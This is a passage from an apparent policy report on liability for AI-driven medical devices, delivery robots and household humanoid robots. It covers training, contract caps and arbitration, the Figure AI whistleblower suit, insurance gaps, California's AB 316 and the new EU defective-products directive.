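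People may also catch fewer errors as errors become rarer, as the inattentive driver in *Benavides* illustrates. Surgeons are better trained than drivers and usually have more reason to concentrate, but they have limited time and may lack an independent source of information. Mello and Guha therefore advise hospitals to consider how much time users have to spot an error and how much of the software's workings they can see. A doctor reviewing a heart-screening result can reread the patient's history or order another test, but a surgeon who uses navigation because the instrument is out of sight has fewer ways to discover that the display is wrong.

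Lawsuits like *Sampson*, in which the doctors accepted a wrong result, cannot show how often professionals fail to catch errors, because patients do not sue over mistakes that doctors notice in time. A better measure would be how many surgeons detect known errors inserted into simulated operations. A developer that blames surgeons for missing errors should have to run such a test, because otherwise nobody knows whether relying on surgeons to catch errors works.

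### When training makes surgery safer

Training counts as safety work if it changes which surgeons use a robot, which patients they choose or how they operate. Intuitive's two supervised operations could do this in principle, but they are only about 1% of the number that experts associated with confidence. Supervising 150 operations for every surgeon would probably be impractical, so a better approach might be to supervise new surgeons until they pass a test and give them harder cases gradually.

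Training is closer to risk shifting if it mainly gives the maker a certificate to show a jury. This is more likely when the maker knows that surgeons ignore its advice but does nothing. Intuitive warned surgeons about limits on patients' weight and previous surgery, but surgeons could disregard them. A maker could program its robot to ask about these risks and notify the hospital before a new surgeon operates on a high-risk patient. It should still allow exceptions, because a patient outside the guidelines may have no better option.

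Liability for training can also lead makers to offer less of it. Several claims against Intuitive allege that its training was inadequate, and a maker might respond to such claims by leaving training to hospitals. Medmarc's advice that implant suppliers avoid discussing product design creates the same problem. Courts could reduce it by holding makers responsible for failing to disclose known dangers or for misleading training, but not for offering more help than the law requires.

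Makers sometimes blame users for problems that better design could solve. Reuters counted at least 16 reports that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic attributed some of the incidents to "user confusion". It told Reuters that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm, that no patient was harmed and that some incidents involved how the data appeared on screen. If many doctors misread a display, redesigning it may be cheaper and more effective than retraining them all.

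Training also cannot prepare surgeons for a software fault that nobody has found yet. A study described by Reuters linked 60 AI medical devices to 182 recalls, and 43% of the recalls happened within a year of the FDA authorising the device. This was about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. A surgeon trained when a product is launched may therefore need new instructions soon afterwards, and again whenever an update changes how the product behaves.

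In the 2023 TruDi recall, Acclarent asked hospitals to stop using the affected curettes with the system and to post the notice where staff would see it. This was a reasonable temporary measure, but it reduced the danger only if staff followed the instructions. The permanent fix was a new software version, which surgeons could not have written themselves, however well Acclarent had trained them.

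## Contract terms and insurance for humanoid and household robots

Companies that sell humanoid and household robots often use contracts that limit what they owe to little or nothing if a robot injures the buyer. American courts usually refuse to enforce such limits for bodily injury. They do enforce arbitration clauses, which keep the buyer's claim away from a jury, but a visitor who never agreed to the contract can generally still go to court. Many of these companies are young and lose money, so a victim's compensation may depend more on the company's insurance than on its contract. Courts have decided few injury claims over these robots, and there is little evidence so far on how liability affects their makers.

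### Robots in warehouses and homes

Few humanoids work near the public yet. Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimates that buyers installed about 20,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025 but that only a few thousand are working, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). Agility Robotics, which makes the Digit humanoid, sold no robots in the first half of 2026 and had revenue of $174,362.

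Earlier versions of Agility's humanoid robot, Digit, had to stay behind physical barriers. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) describes Digit 5, which Agility built to work without them. It uses sensors and AI to detect people nearby, and stops or sits down to avoid hitting them. Legged robots are still harder to make safe than wheeled ones, partly because they can fall on someone if they lose power. Agility's chief business officer says the company will reach homes only by way of industry.

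Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours of operation. Even if they hurt no one in that time, the true injury rate could be as high as one per 21,700 hours, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a fleet of 10,000 household robots, each working four hours a day (1,460 hours a year), could injure up to about 670 people a year. Agility's record is an even weaker guide to safety in homes because those robots worked behind barriers.

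Other companies have gone straight to the home market. 1X sells NEO, a soft-bodied, slow-moving humanoid, for $20,000. Merritt (2026), in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, notes that it still needs human help. Ian Stewart, a product liability lawyer writing for the insurance claims association CLM, estimates that NEO is roughly 60% to 70% autonomous. An operator in California wearing a virtual-reality headset handles the rest and can see into the buyer's home. NEO's newer hands can sense touch and control their force, but Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, considers limited autonomy the remaining obstacle to everyday chores.

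Developers need to test in real homes, because a laboratory kitchen lacks the clutter, pets and children of an ordinary one. A San Francisco host is suing The Bot Company for $12,000, alleging that it booked a house under false pretences and used it as a laboratory for household robots without permission (Popa, 2026, *Kyle Vogt's Bot Company is being sued*). Vogt was Cruise's chief executive when its car dragged the pedestrian in 2023. The suit is not about an injury, but if the claim is true, the company did useful safety work in a way that exposed a homeowner to risks they had not accepted.

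### What buyers agree to

1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) cap the company's total liability at the buyer's deposit, even if 1X was negligent. Hello Robot's *Terms of Sale* cover Stretch 4, a wheeled robot with an arm, and describe it as "a potentially dangerous robot".

| | NEO pre-order | Stretch 4 sale |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Personal and domestic only | Professional research and development outside homes |
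| Most the company will pay | The deposit | The amount the buyer paid or owes |
| Injuries | The cap covers negligence | The company disclaims all responsibility for injury from any use |
| Buyer must cover the company's losses | No | Yes, if they arise from the buyer's acts or omissions |
| Disputes | Courts in Santa Clara County, California | Binding arbitration in Martinez, California |

The NEO cap may never apply to an injury, because it covers the period before the customer has a robot. To receive one, the customer must accept separate terms of sale, which could be stricter or more generous.

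Hello Robot sells Stretch 4 only as an "Evaluation Kit" because it does not yet have the radio-equipment authorisation that American rules require. The label is therefore unrelated to how hard the robot's arm can hit someone. After an accident in a home, Hello Robot could still use the label to argue that it never meant families to use the robot. The label resembles Tesla's "beta" label, which Judge Bloom did not accept as proof of danger without evidence of what "beta" meant.

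Other makers restrict use in similar ways. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2023) warn that its four-legged robot is not intended for use in homes or near children, except as its documentation provides. Menlo's *Asimov 1 Terms* require buyers to use its robot only in "safe environments". These limits reduce injuries if buyers follow them. A maker could enforce them by checking who its buyers are or making the robot stop when its cameras detect a child. Without such enforcement, the limits mainly give the maker an argument that the buyer misused the robot, much as Tesla relied on limits in its manual that its software did not enforce.

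### Which clauses courts enforce after an injury

American courts began rejecting injury disclaimers for consumer products in the 1960s. *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960) involved a car that Claus Henningsen had bought under a contract limiting the maker's duty to replacing defective parts. His wife, Helen, was driving when the steering apparently failed, and she was hurt in the crash. New Jersey's highest court refused to enforce the limit because the big carmakers all used the same terms and buyers could not bargain over them. It also let Helen sue, although she had not bought the car.

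The Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted, now presumes that a limit on damages for personal injury from consumer goods is too unfair to enforce. The Third Restatement goes further and gives no effect to disclaimers by sellers of new products when a defect physically harms someone. Without these rules, a contractual cap on damages would remove most of the maker's incentive to test. If a $20,000 robot caused a $500,000 injury and the maker owed only the purchase price, the maker would pay 4% of the harm. In the earlier example of 10,000 robots, testing paid for itself only if the maker paid at least two thirds of the harm.

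Courts are more likely to enforce a cap for other losses, such as the cost of a robot that stops working. They also tend to protect businesses less than consumers, on the theory that a business can negotiate. A university that buys Stretch 4 might therefore have to honour its promise to cover Hello Robot's losses. If its staff used the robot carelessly and hurt a visitor, the visitor could sue Hello Robot, and Hello Robot would then ask the university to pay.

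Arbitration clauses hold up much better in court because federal law protects them, and they can cover injury claims, as *Wilkins v. Cruise* showed. The arbitrator may still award full compensation, so the clause does not necessarily reduce what an individual victim receives.

The rental agreement for Moxie, a companion robot for children, includes an arbitration clause and bans class actions. Such a ban matters more for minor injuries to many people than for serious injuries. Someone with a broken arm has reason to sue alone, but if a robot model's gripper pinched thousands of people's fingers, few of them would pay for a lawyer over so small an injury. The maker would then have little financial reason to redesign the gripper.

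Even a clause that no court would enforce can save a company money if customers believe it. A buyer who reads that 1X owes no more than the deposit may never ask a lawyer. 1X adds that some states restrict such limits and that they "may not apply to you", but it leaves the buyer to find out whether they do. It also says it intends the section to be only as broad as New Jersey law permits, probably because New Jersey penalises companies that put unlawful terms in consumer contracts.

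### Injured people who never signed

A contract generally binds only the people who agree to it. For most of the nineteenth century, this rule hurt victims, because they usually could not sue a manufacturer without having a contract with it. Sharkey describes how *MacPherson v. Buick*, a 1916 New York case, changed this for cars. Before the decision, only the dealer could sue Buick over a defective car. Afterwards, the driver or even a pedestrian could sue too. Because of the same change, a visitor injured by a household robot can sue the maker without having accepted its liability cap or arbitration clause.

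The best example so far involves a six-wheeled delivery robot made by Starship Technologies. In September 2023, it crossed in front of Trudy Perez, a 73-year-old parking attendant who was working at Arizona State University. She alleges that it suddenly reversed as she walked behind it and knocked her down, fracturing her spine. According to the police report cited in KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026), the robot drove away and then reversed a second time. 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered 'Promo Codes' to Apologize* reports that a Starship employee asked the police for her details so that he could offer insurance information and "promo codes".

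Perez is suing Starship for strict product liability and negligence. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (2026) reports that she also named Starship's unidentified remote operator as a defendant. Arizona requires someone to monitor each delivery robot and be able to take control of it. Perez alleges that the operator either failed to intervene or steered the robot into her. Starship denies responsibility and blames Perez's own negligence, her earlier injuries and a third party.

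What Starship would need to fix depends on whether the software or the operator chose to reverse the robot. If the software did, the company could train it to check behind the robot and test it with people walking close by. If the operator did, Starship would need better cameras, training or staffing. An employer normally pays for its employees' negligence at work, so Starship should have a reason to reduce both kinds of mistake. Starship also holds the best evidence, including the robot's video, which it gave to the police.

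*Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) reports that a New Jersey cyclist plans to sue Uber and an autonomous-vehicle company after a robot allegedly hit him. These claims do not yet show how a jury would decide a robot injury case, let alone one in which a household robot injures a member of the family.

In a home, it is harder to tell who has accepted the maker's terms. The buyer's spouse might have accepted them when using the robot's app, but a child or a cleaner probably would not have. As with driverless taxis, makers therefore face juries mainly over injuries to people who have not accepted the terms. This should encourage makers to train and test their robots around children and visitors, as well as around owners who have watched the instruction video.

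### Whether software is a product

Disclaimers still generally protect the makers of ordinary software. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* argues that software kept its contractual protection because it seldom causes physical harm and because courts have struggled to define careful programming. Tort law also usually leaves purely financial losses to contracts. If an accounting program loses a company's records, the company may be bound by the licence it accepted. If software moves a robot's arm into someone's face, the injury is bodily, so that reason for deferring to the contract no longer applies.

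A robot is clearly a product, so its maker cannot avoid product liability just by saying that the mistake was in the code. Whether something counts as a product matters more for a company that supplies only software, such as a model or a downloadable skill for folding laundry, because courts have traditionally looked for a physical object. Courts might also treat the work of NEO's remote operators as a service, which strict liability does not normally cover. A victim might then need to prove negligence if an operator caused the injury, but only a defect if the robot was acting by itself.

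*Garcia v. Character Technologies* moved the law towards treating AI software as a product. The judge allowed product liability claims over the chatbot app's design but distinguished them from complaints about the ideas it expressed. That distinction should help people injured by robots, since their complaints are about movements rather than ideas. But the ruling came from one trial judge at an early stage of the case, and no appeals court will review it there because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

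Trial judges had already disagreed about whether product liability claims could proceed against social media apps. In 2023, a federal judge in California compared the apps' individual features with physical products and allowed some of the claims. A state judge in Los Angeles dismissed the product liability claims but let the families sue for negligence. A federal appeals court had also allowed a negligent-design suit over a Snapchat filter that displayed users' speed and allegedly encouraged reckless driving. Developers therefore have no single national rule on whether their software is a product. They can avoid some of the uncertainty by testing as if the stricter rule applied.

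Some lawyers doubt that product law can handle a robot that keeps learning. Stewart asks what a claimant would call defective if the robot's behaviour had changed since the sale. Sharkey is more confident, because manufacturers' duties already continue after a sale. In an asbestos case, the Supreme Court held that a turbine maker could be responsible for warning about dangerous parts that another company added, if the turbine maker had reason to expect them. By analogy, a robot maker that lets its product learn in people's homes should expect it to learn some unsafe behaviour. This gives the maker a reason to monitor what its robots learn and to limit how far they can change without new tests.

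Hyperdimensional instead proposes dividing the risk by contract. AI systems representing the developer and the customer would negotiate terms for each use, so a florist might get generous cover and a hospital much less. In return, developers would be protected from injury lawsuits, and lawmakers could set minimum terms. One reader objected that the difficult question is what a careless developer owes to a stranger who signed nothing. The proposal allows for payments to third parties, but neither negotiator would represent them, so lawmakers would have to set those payments high enough to preserve the incentive for safety.

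### The lawsuit against Figure AI

Liability can improve safety only if employees who know about a danger can persuade their company to act. Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the humanoid maker Figure AI, says he could not persuade Figure. He filed a complaint in federal court in California on November 21, 2025, alleging that the company dismissed him for raising safety concerns, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

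*‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, a blog post about the complaint, reports Gruendel's allegation that in impact tests, Figure's second-generation robot produced more than 20 times the force that causes pain, enough to fracture an adult's skull. A malfunctioning robot also allegedly punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a quarter-inch gash in the steel. Gruendel says that Figure dropped a certification for the emergency stop and removed another safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked.

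His most relevant allegation is that Figure's executives showed investors a detailed safety plan, then weakened it once the funding round had closed. If this is true, the investors' interest in safety influenced the company only while it needed their money. Figure dismissed him on September 2, 2025, weeks after a pay raise and a positive review, and gave a "change in business direction" as the reason.

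Figure's spokesperson said Gruendel was dismissed for poor performance and called his allegations falsehoods. The company intends to refute them in court, as VnExpress' *Engineer says he was fired* also reports. In June 2025, Gruendel had publicly praised Figure's "safety-forward approach", although that post was about the robot's battery. His complaint does not prove that Figure's robots are dangerous, and he describes an older model than the Figure 03, which the company has since tested in homes.

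If a Figure robot injured someone, internal warnings like these could matter more than any contract, because the victim could cite them in seeking punitive damages. The sensible response is to take the precautions that the engineers recommend. A company could instead discourage engineers from writing down their concerns, but laws against retaliation make that riskier by letting a dismissed engineer sue long before a robot hurts a customer.

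### What insurance covers

A jury award does not help a victim if the manufacturer cannot pay it. Agility had an operating loss of $140 million in 2025 on revenue of about $1.8 million, and it is better funded than most start-ups. Insurance can pay instead, but Stewart warns that existing policies may leave gaps in coverage for household robots. A homeowner's policy might cover a visitor's injury, and so might the manufacturer's, though the manufacturer's insurer probably did not have in mind a robot that changes its behaviour. Most cyber policies exclude bodily injury. Insurers call it "silent AI" when a policy neither expressly includes nor excludes harm caused by AI.

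Some insurers are now making the exclusion explicit. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, made optional exclusions for generative AI available from January 2026. It is unclear how these would apply to robots, because an insurer and a robot maker could disagree about whether a model that produces motor commands is generative AI. If injuries were excluded, the maker would have to pay for them itself, which would give a wealthy maker more reason to prevent them but leave a poor maker's victims uncompensated.

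Stewart expects insurers to examine companies that use AI more closely when their policies come up for renewal. He advises robot makers to keep thorough records of safety tests and to agree on policy wording that expressly covers systems that learn. Camera footage from before an accident would help too, but a camera that runs all day in a home creates its own liability. Illinois, for instance, allows damages of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation for collecting biometric data, such as face scans, without consent. A maker might therefore keep less footage than an insurer or an injured visitor would want.

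Scholars have long disagreed about whether insurance makes products safer. The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in 2012 that insurers can act like private regulators by collecting data on accidents and charging careful customers less. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 that insurers often do little of this, because checking a customer's safety is expensive and competitors can benefit from what one insurer learns.

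In the earlier example of 10,000 robots, testing cost $2 million and cut expected harm by $3 million a year. If the insurer cannot tell a tested fleet from an untested one, it charges the same for both, and the maker saves nothing on its premium by testing. If the premium falls by half of the reduction in harm, the maker saves $1.5 million, which is less than the testing cost. The testing pays for itself only if the premium falls by at least two thirds of the reduction. Insurers have little past data on humanoids, so at first they would need to judge the tests directly.

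A legal minimum can at least ensure that some money is available. Josh Kolsrud, a lawyer whom KYMA interviewed about the Starship case, said that Arizona requires at least $100,000 of insurance on each delivery robot. That could be much less than the cost of a fractured spine. But insuring each robot separately helps when a whole fleet fails at once. In the earlier example of a bad update, the maker could pay only 4% of each $50,000 injury. With $100,000 of cover per robot, every victim could be paid in full, provided the insurer could pay the $500 million total. An insurer that might owe that much would have good reason to ask how the maker tests its updates.

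### New laws on AI defences and waivers

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The section took effect on January 1, 2026. It comes from Assembly Bill 316, which passed its final Assembly vote 78 to 0 and became law on October 13, 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025). California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* records that labour unions supported an earlier version of the bill, while the technology group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it.

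The ban may change little in practice. The law firm Baker Botts calls it narrow and says that some AI developers have tried to use the defence it bars, but Ramakrishnan searched for a similar argument and found none. Strict product liability already makes the defence difficult to use, because a design can be defective no matter who or what chose the movement.

Defendants can still dispute causation and argue that the harm was unforeseeable. A robot maker could not say "the robot decided to grab the child's arm", but it could say that no reasonable test would have revealed that the robot might do so. Makers therefore have a reason to test widely, since their test records would support this argument. The ban also applies to people who use AI, so an owner whose robot hurts a guest cannot simply say that the robot acted on its own either.

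The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would regulate contract terms directly, which AB 316 does not. The bill would classify AI systems as products, create a federal right to sue over defective ones, and stop developers from using contracts to make people waive their rights or to limit liability unreasonably. For household robots, it would matter most to buyers who face arbitration and to victims suing a separate software supplier, because courts already reject most injury disclaimers for the robot itself. Congress has not passed the bill, which will expire unless it passes before the session ends in January 2027.

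The SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft in early December 2026, according to the AI policy publication Transformer. It would make developers of the most advanced models liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A visitor injured by a household robot might then have a claim against the company whose model controlled it, even if the robot's maker had gone bankrupt. The draft is about frontier AI in general, though, so it might not cover a robot that runs on its maker's own small model.

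## The new European directive on defective products

The European Union's new directive on defective products removes several ways for robot makers to avoid paying for injuries. Software now counts as a product, makers are liable for faulty updates, and no contract can limit what they owe an injured person. Claimants still have to prove a defect, though courts must presume one in some cases. These rules should reward testing and record-keeping, but nobody has measured this effect yet because they cover only products marketed after December 8, 2026.

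*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive, which still governs products already on the market. Member states must turn its articles into national law, while its recitals explain the articles and help courts interpret them. An older robot might later come under the new rules because, according to the recitals, a product counts as new once an update, or its own continued learning, has substantially modified it.

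### Software, online services and free code

Under the new EU directive, software counts as a product, whether it runs on the robot or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. A person injured by a robot can therefore bring a product claim against the company that supplied its AI model. American courts disagree about whether software is a product.

The directive also covers digital services, such as voice assistants, that a product needs for one of its functions, if they are within the maker's control. Internet access is not covered, but a product that becomes dangerous when the connection drops can be defective. A robot that depends on an online model therefore needs to be able to stop safely by itself, and its developer has reason to test this by cutting the connection mid-task. It is less clear whether the remote operators who help 1X's NEO with chores provide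 a digital service, since a person is moving the robot.

The directive exempts free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside any commercial activity. If a volunteer's obstacle-avoidance program fails and someone is injured, the victim cannot use the directive to sue the volunteer, but can sue a robot maker that built the program into its product. The maker therefore has reason to test free code as carefully as code it buys. A gap remains when owners install such code themselves, because a maker does not become responsible for added software just by making it technically possible to install.

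Software does not qualify for the exemption just because a company gives it away. Januschewsky, an Austrian software developer, doubts in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) that a free tool on a company's website would qualify. NVIDIA's GR00T model probably would not qualify either, because NVIDIA sells the chips it runs on.

### The safety people are entitled to expect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that a person is entitled to expect. Courts consider what the public is entitled to expect, not what a particular buyer expected, which makes it harder for a company to lower the standard by promising less. Instructions and labelling still count, but according to the recitals, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Foreseeable use includes lapses of concentration and the behaviour of children. A maker of household robots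 therefore gains more from testing how the robot reacts when a child grabs its arm than from a manual that tells families to keep children away.

Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale. Under the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. Suppose a robot learns to carry laundry faster by taking corners more tightly, and knocks a guest down the stairs. The manufacturer cannot avoid liability by showing that it never taught the robot this route. It therefore has reason to limit what its robots can learn without new tests, and to save earlier versions so that it can undo a dangerous change.

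Article 7 does not specify how capable a robot has to be. In a case like the Cruise car's first impact, a European court could decide that the public is entitled to expect the car to react as fast as a computer can, or only as fast as a careful driver would. The claimant does not have to propose an alternative design, but evidence that one existed would presumably help.

The directive also addresses companies' fear that redesigning a product will look like admitting the old version was defective, a fear that seems to have delayed new medical devices in the United States. Under the directive, a product is not defective merely because its maker later released a better version or an update. Courts can still weigh the update alongside other evidence, and they must take recalls into account, so a cautious company may not be completely reassured.

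### Identical devices and the pacemaker ruling

In *Boston Scientific* (C-503/13), decided in 2015, the EU's Court of Justice allowed courts to treat a whole group of devices as defective. A manufacturer had found that a component in some of its pacemakers could deteriorate and cause them to fail early. Two patients had their pacemakers replaced, and their health insurer sought the cost of the operations, although nobody had shown that either pacemaker had the fault.

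The Court held that patients did not have to prove that their own pacemaker was defective. Patients depend on pacemakers to stay alive, so they are entitled to expect a very high level of safety. If devices in the same group or production series have a potential defect, a court may treat each of them as defective. The Court also counted the cost of replacement surgery as damage if the operation was necessary to remove the danger.

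The new directive's recitals contain a somewhat narrower version of the rule, under which a court should be able to find a product defective if it belongs to the same production series as one "already proven to be defective". They connect this to products with an especially high risk of harming people, such as life-sustaining medical devices. Driverless cars and heavy humanoids might qualify, but a robot vacuum cleaner probably would not.

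The reasoning fits learned behaviour well. Robots running the same version of a model have exactly the same software, whereas pacemakers from one factory may differ in how well their seals hold. If a court finds that a version makes robots swing an arm into people who approach from behind, the next victim should not need to prove the defect again, only that it caused the injury. The argument is weaker if the robots have different hardware or have kept learning separately since they were sold.

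A developer that loses a single case could therefore face many more successful claims, which gives it a strong reason to look for faults shared across its fleet. It also has a reason to settle the first claim quietly. Member states must publish final judgments from their appeal courts and highest courts, and the European Commission must collect them in a public database, but neither duty covers settlements.

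Replacement costs matter less for robots than for pacemakers, because updating a robot's software requires no surgery and the directive does not compensate owners for damage to the defective product itself.

### Suing the robot's maker and its suppliers

Under Article 8, an injured person can sue the robot's manufacturer and the manufacturer of a defective component, such as its AI model. If the robot's manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer and any representative the manufacturer has formally appointed in the EU are also liable. If neither exists, the company that stores and ships the robot can be liable. A European firm that imports humanoid robots from California or China therefore has reason to ask for test results before selling the robots.

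The directive's definition of a manufacturer includes a company that builds a product for its own use. This would cover a driverless-taxi company that puts its own cars into service, so a European passenger would not have to argue that a ride is a product.

Under Article 12, companies liable for the same injury are jointly and severally liable, so the victim can collect the whole loss from any of them. Article 14 lets the one that paid seek money from the others under national law. Joint liability gives a model developer a reason to make its model safer, since it may have to pay in full when a small robot maker goes bankrupt. It could also lead large developers to stop supplying small robot makers, as DuPont stopped supplying implant makers. Congress took almost the opposite approach to suppliers of implant materials.

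Under the directive, a supplier is liable only if it provided a defective component, so advising on a robot's design is not enough. Even then, it is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the robot's design or from the robot maker's instructions. To use this defence, a model developer would need to keep old versions of its model and records of which robots it tested them on.

A robot maker that retrains somebody else's model may become the manufacturer of the modified version if the retraining is a "substantial modification" made outside the original developer's control. Where no safety regulation sets its own threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the developer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and makes the product more dangerous or dangerous in a new way. The robot maker can avoid liability as the manufacturer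 by proving that the injury came from a part it had not modified. Running both versions of the model on the robot's recorded camera images could provide that proof.

Article 12 lets a robot maker promise a small software company that it will not try to recover compensation paid to victims from that company, though the company remains liable to the victims themselves. This may help start-ups get contracts, but it also gives them less reason to test their software. The robot maker should then test the software itself. According to the law firm Covington (2025), Germany and Slovakia left this provision out of their draft laws. The German government considered it unnecessary because existing contract law already allowed such agreements.

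### Updates and missing updates

A maker can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. Article 11(2) removes this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a connected service within the maker's control. Under Article 4, a maker keeps control as long as it can send updates, so nearly every connected robot remains within its maker's control.

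Each new software version can create liability as serious as that from the original sale, so the maker has reason to repeat its safety tests before every release, try each update on a few robots first, and prepare a quick way to reverse it.

The same rule applies when a product is defective because it lacks an update needed to keep it safe. The directive does not require makers to provide updates. But if a maker learns that its robots trip over toddlers and does nothing, it cannot defend itself by showing that the robots met the standards in force when it sold them.

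A robot's maker may avoid liability if the owner failed to install a safety update. A visitor injured by the robot might then have a claim only against the owner, unless the software was already defective when the maker sold the robot. Makers could prevent such injuries by installing safety updates automatically, or by keeping the robot still until the owner accepts them.

A company could also try to end its control by giving up the ability to send updates. This would be a bad choice for a successful robot maker, because it would lose the cheapest way to correct a whole fleet, but it might appeal to a struggling one that no longer wants to support old machines. In most cases, liability ends ten years after a product goes on the market. Ordinary updates do not restart this period, but a substantial modification does.

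### Getting evidence and presuming a defect

The developer usually holds the evidence about why a robot moved as it did. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees them. It can also require the defendant to present complex data in an understandable form.

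If the claimant still cannot prove the whole case, Article 10 provides several presumptions, all of which the defendant can rebut:

| What has happened | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence as required | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use | The product was defective |
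| The product was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The last presumption suits learned behaviour best. The recitals name machine learning as a source of technical complexity, and claimants can show that proof is too difficult without explaining how an AI system works.

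Easier proof can change whether testing pays. In the earlier example of 10,000 robots, the maker paid for 56% of the harm, less than the two thirds at which testing broke even. Suppose 20% of victims still never identify the cause, but the new rules cut the share of the rest who give up from 30% to 10%. The maker would pay for

0.8 × 0.9 = 72%

of the harm. Testing would then save it $2.16 million, slightly more than the $2 million it costs. The share who give up has to fall below about 17% for this to happen, and no data yet show whether it will.

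Article 9 applies only once a case is in court. Erin Ralph, the Texas patient who wanted to question a navigation system's maker before deciding whether to sue, would have had to rely on national rules in Europe too. Article 9 also covers only evidence that the defendant has. A company that never tested its robot around children has no test results to disclose. The court would presume a defect if a law required the robot to be able to record its operation and it could not. Where no such law applies, a maker may still prefer to record little.

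*EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), by the law firm Reed Smith, warns that many member states do not treat communications with in-house lawyers as confidential. An engineer's warning to the legal department could therefore become evidence, like the internal warnings alleged at Figure AI.

### A visitor's claim after an update

Suppose a company sells a household robot in Germany in 2027. A year later, it releases an update that lets the robot clear tables faster. The next evening, the robot's arm swings sideways and breaks the wrist of a visitor reaching for a glass. Her losses come to €40,000.

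She sues the maker. She gives the court her hospital records and a statement from the owner that the robot had never moved so quickly before. This should make her claim plausible, so she asks for the robot's log and video, the test results for the update, and reports of similar accidents. The court could limit the request to the versions just before and after the update, and order the maker to turn the raw sensor data into a readable timeline.

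If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the robot was defective. If it complies, the records might show that it tested the faster movement on 5,000 simulated tables but never with a person reaching across one. The court might then decide that the arm's swing was an obvious malfunction. If not, the visitor can argue that she cannot reasonably prove why a neural network chose that movement. If the court accepts this, she has to show only that a defect is likely, and the gap in the tests would help her. Once she has established a defect, the link to her injury should be easy to prove, because a broken wrist is typical of an arm that does not stop for people.

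The maker can still rebut the presumption. The video might show that the arm had already stopped when she slipped and fell against it. The maker could also present tests in which the updated robot reliably stopped for people reaching across a table. Tests it ran before the release would be more convincing than tests it ran after she sued, so the maker benefits from testing early.

Proving that the original software was safe would not help the maker, because the update was within its control. The owner's carelessness in leaving the robot running during dinner would not reduce the payment. The maker could try the defence for defects that nobody could have discovered, but a person reaching across a table is easy to foresee. If the fault lay in another company's model, the maker could pay the €40,000 and then seek the money from that company.

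### The Florida crash under European rules

Under Article 13, another person's fault does not reduce what the maker of a defective product owes the victim. This rule would have made a large difference in *Benavides*, where the jury put most of the blame on the driver. The table covers a hypothetical case in which a European court also finds the car defective and puts the victims' loss at the same $129 million.

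| | Florida verdict | Under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation Tesla owes | $42.6 million | $129 million |
| Driver's share, about $86 million | Not owed by Tesla | Tesla pays it and can try to recover it under national law |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | None |
| Tesla's total before any recovery | $242.6 million | $129 million |

Under the directive, Tesla would owe three times as much in compensation but just over half as much in total. The European figure is probably too high, because member states calculate compensation in their own ways and their courts rarely award nearly as much as American courts.

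Under Article 13, recording drivers also benefits a manufacturer less than it would under the proposal of Guerra and colleagues, because proof that the driver was careless does not reduce what the manufacturer owes a bystander. Most drivers could not repay the manufacturer an $86 million share. The manufacturer therefore gains more by designing the car to handle a distracted driver than by documenting the distraction. Likewise, a surgeon's mistake with a defective robot does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient.

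Recordings are still valuable when the careless person is the victim, because a court may then reduce or refuse compensation. A driver who was hurt while reaching for a phone, for example, might receive little. The maker owes nothing under the directive if its product was not defective, whoever the victim is and even if the person who caused the accident has no money.

### Contracts and uncovered losses

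Article 15 prevents contracts and national laws from limiting what a company owes an injured person under the directive. A cap like the one in 1X's pre-order terms would have no effect on such a claim. American courts already reject most such limits for bodily injury, but the European ban also covers damage to private property and loss of private data. A robot maker can still require its suppliers or business customers, by contract, to reimburse it. The directive does not specifically address arbitration clauses, which other consumer laws restrict.

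The directive protects people, not businesses. If a warehouse robot breaks a worker's arm, the worker can claim under the directive. If the robot destroys €200,000 of stock, the warehouse cannot, because the stock is only for professional use. It has to rely on its contract or on other national law. This weakens the manufacturer's incentive to fix a robot that keeps hitting shelves, even though the robot may later hit a person.

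The directive also leaves a gap when a maker is insolvent, because it does not require makers to carry insurance. Member states may set up funds, preferably without public money, for people harmed by products whose makers have gone bankrupt. Such a fund would compensate victims, but it would give makers a reason to test their products only if it charged riskier makers more.

### Machinery rules and the delayed AI Act

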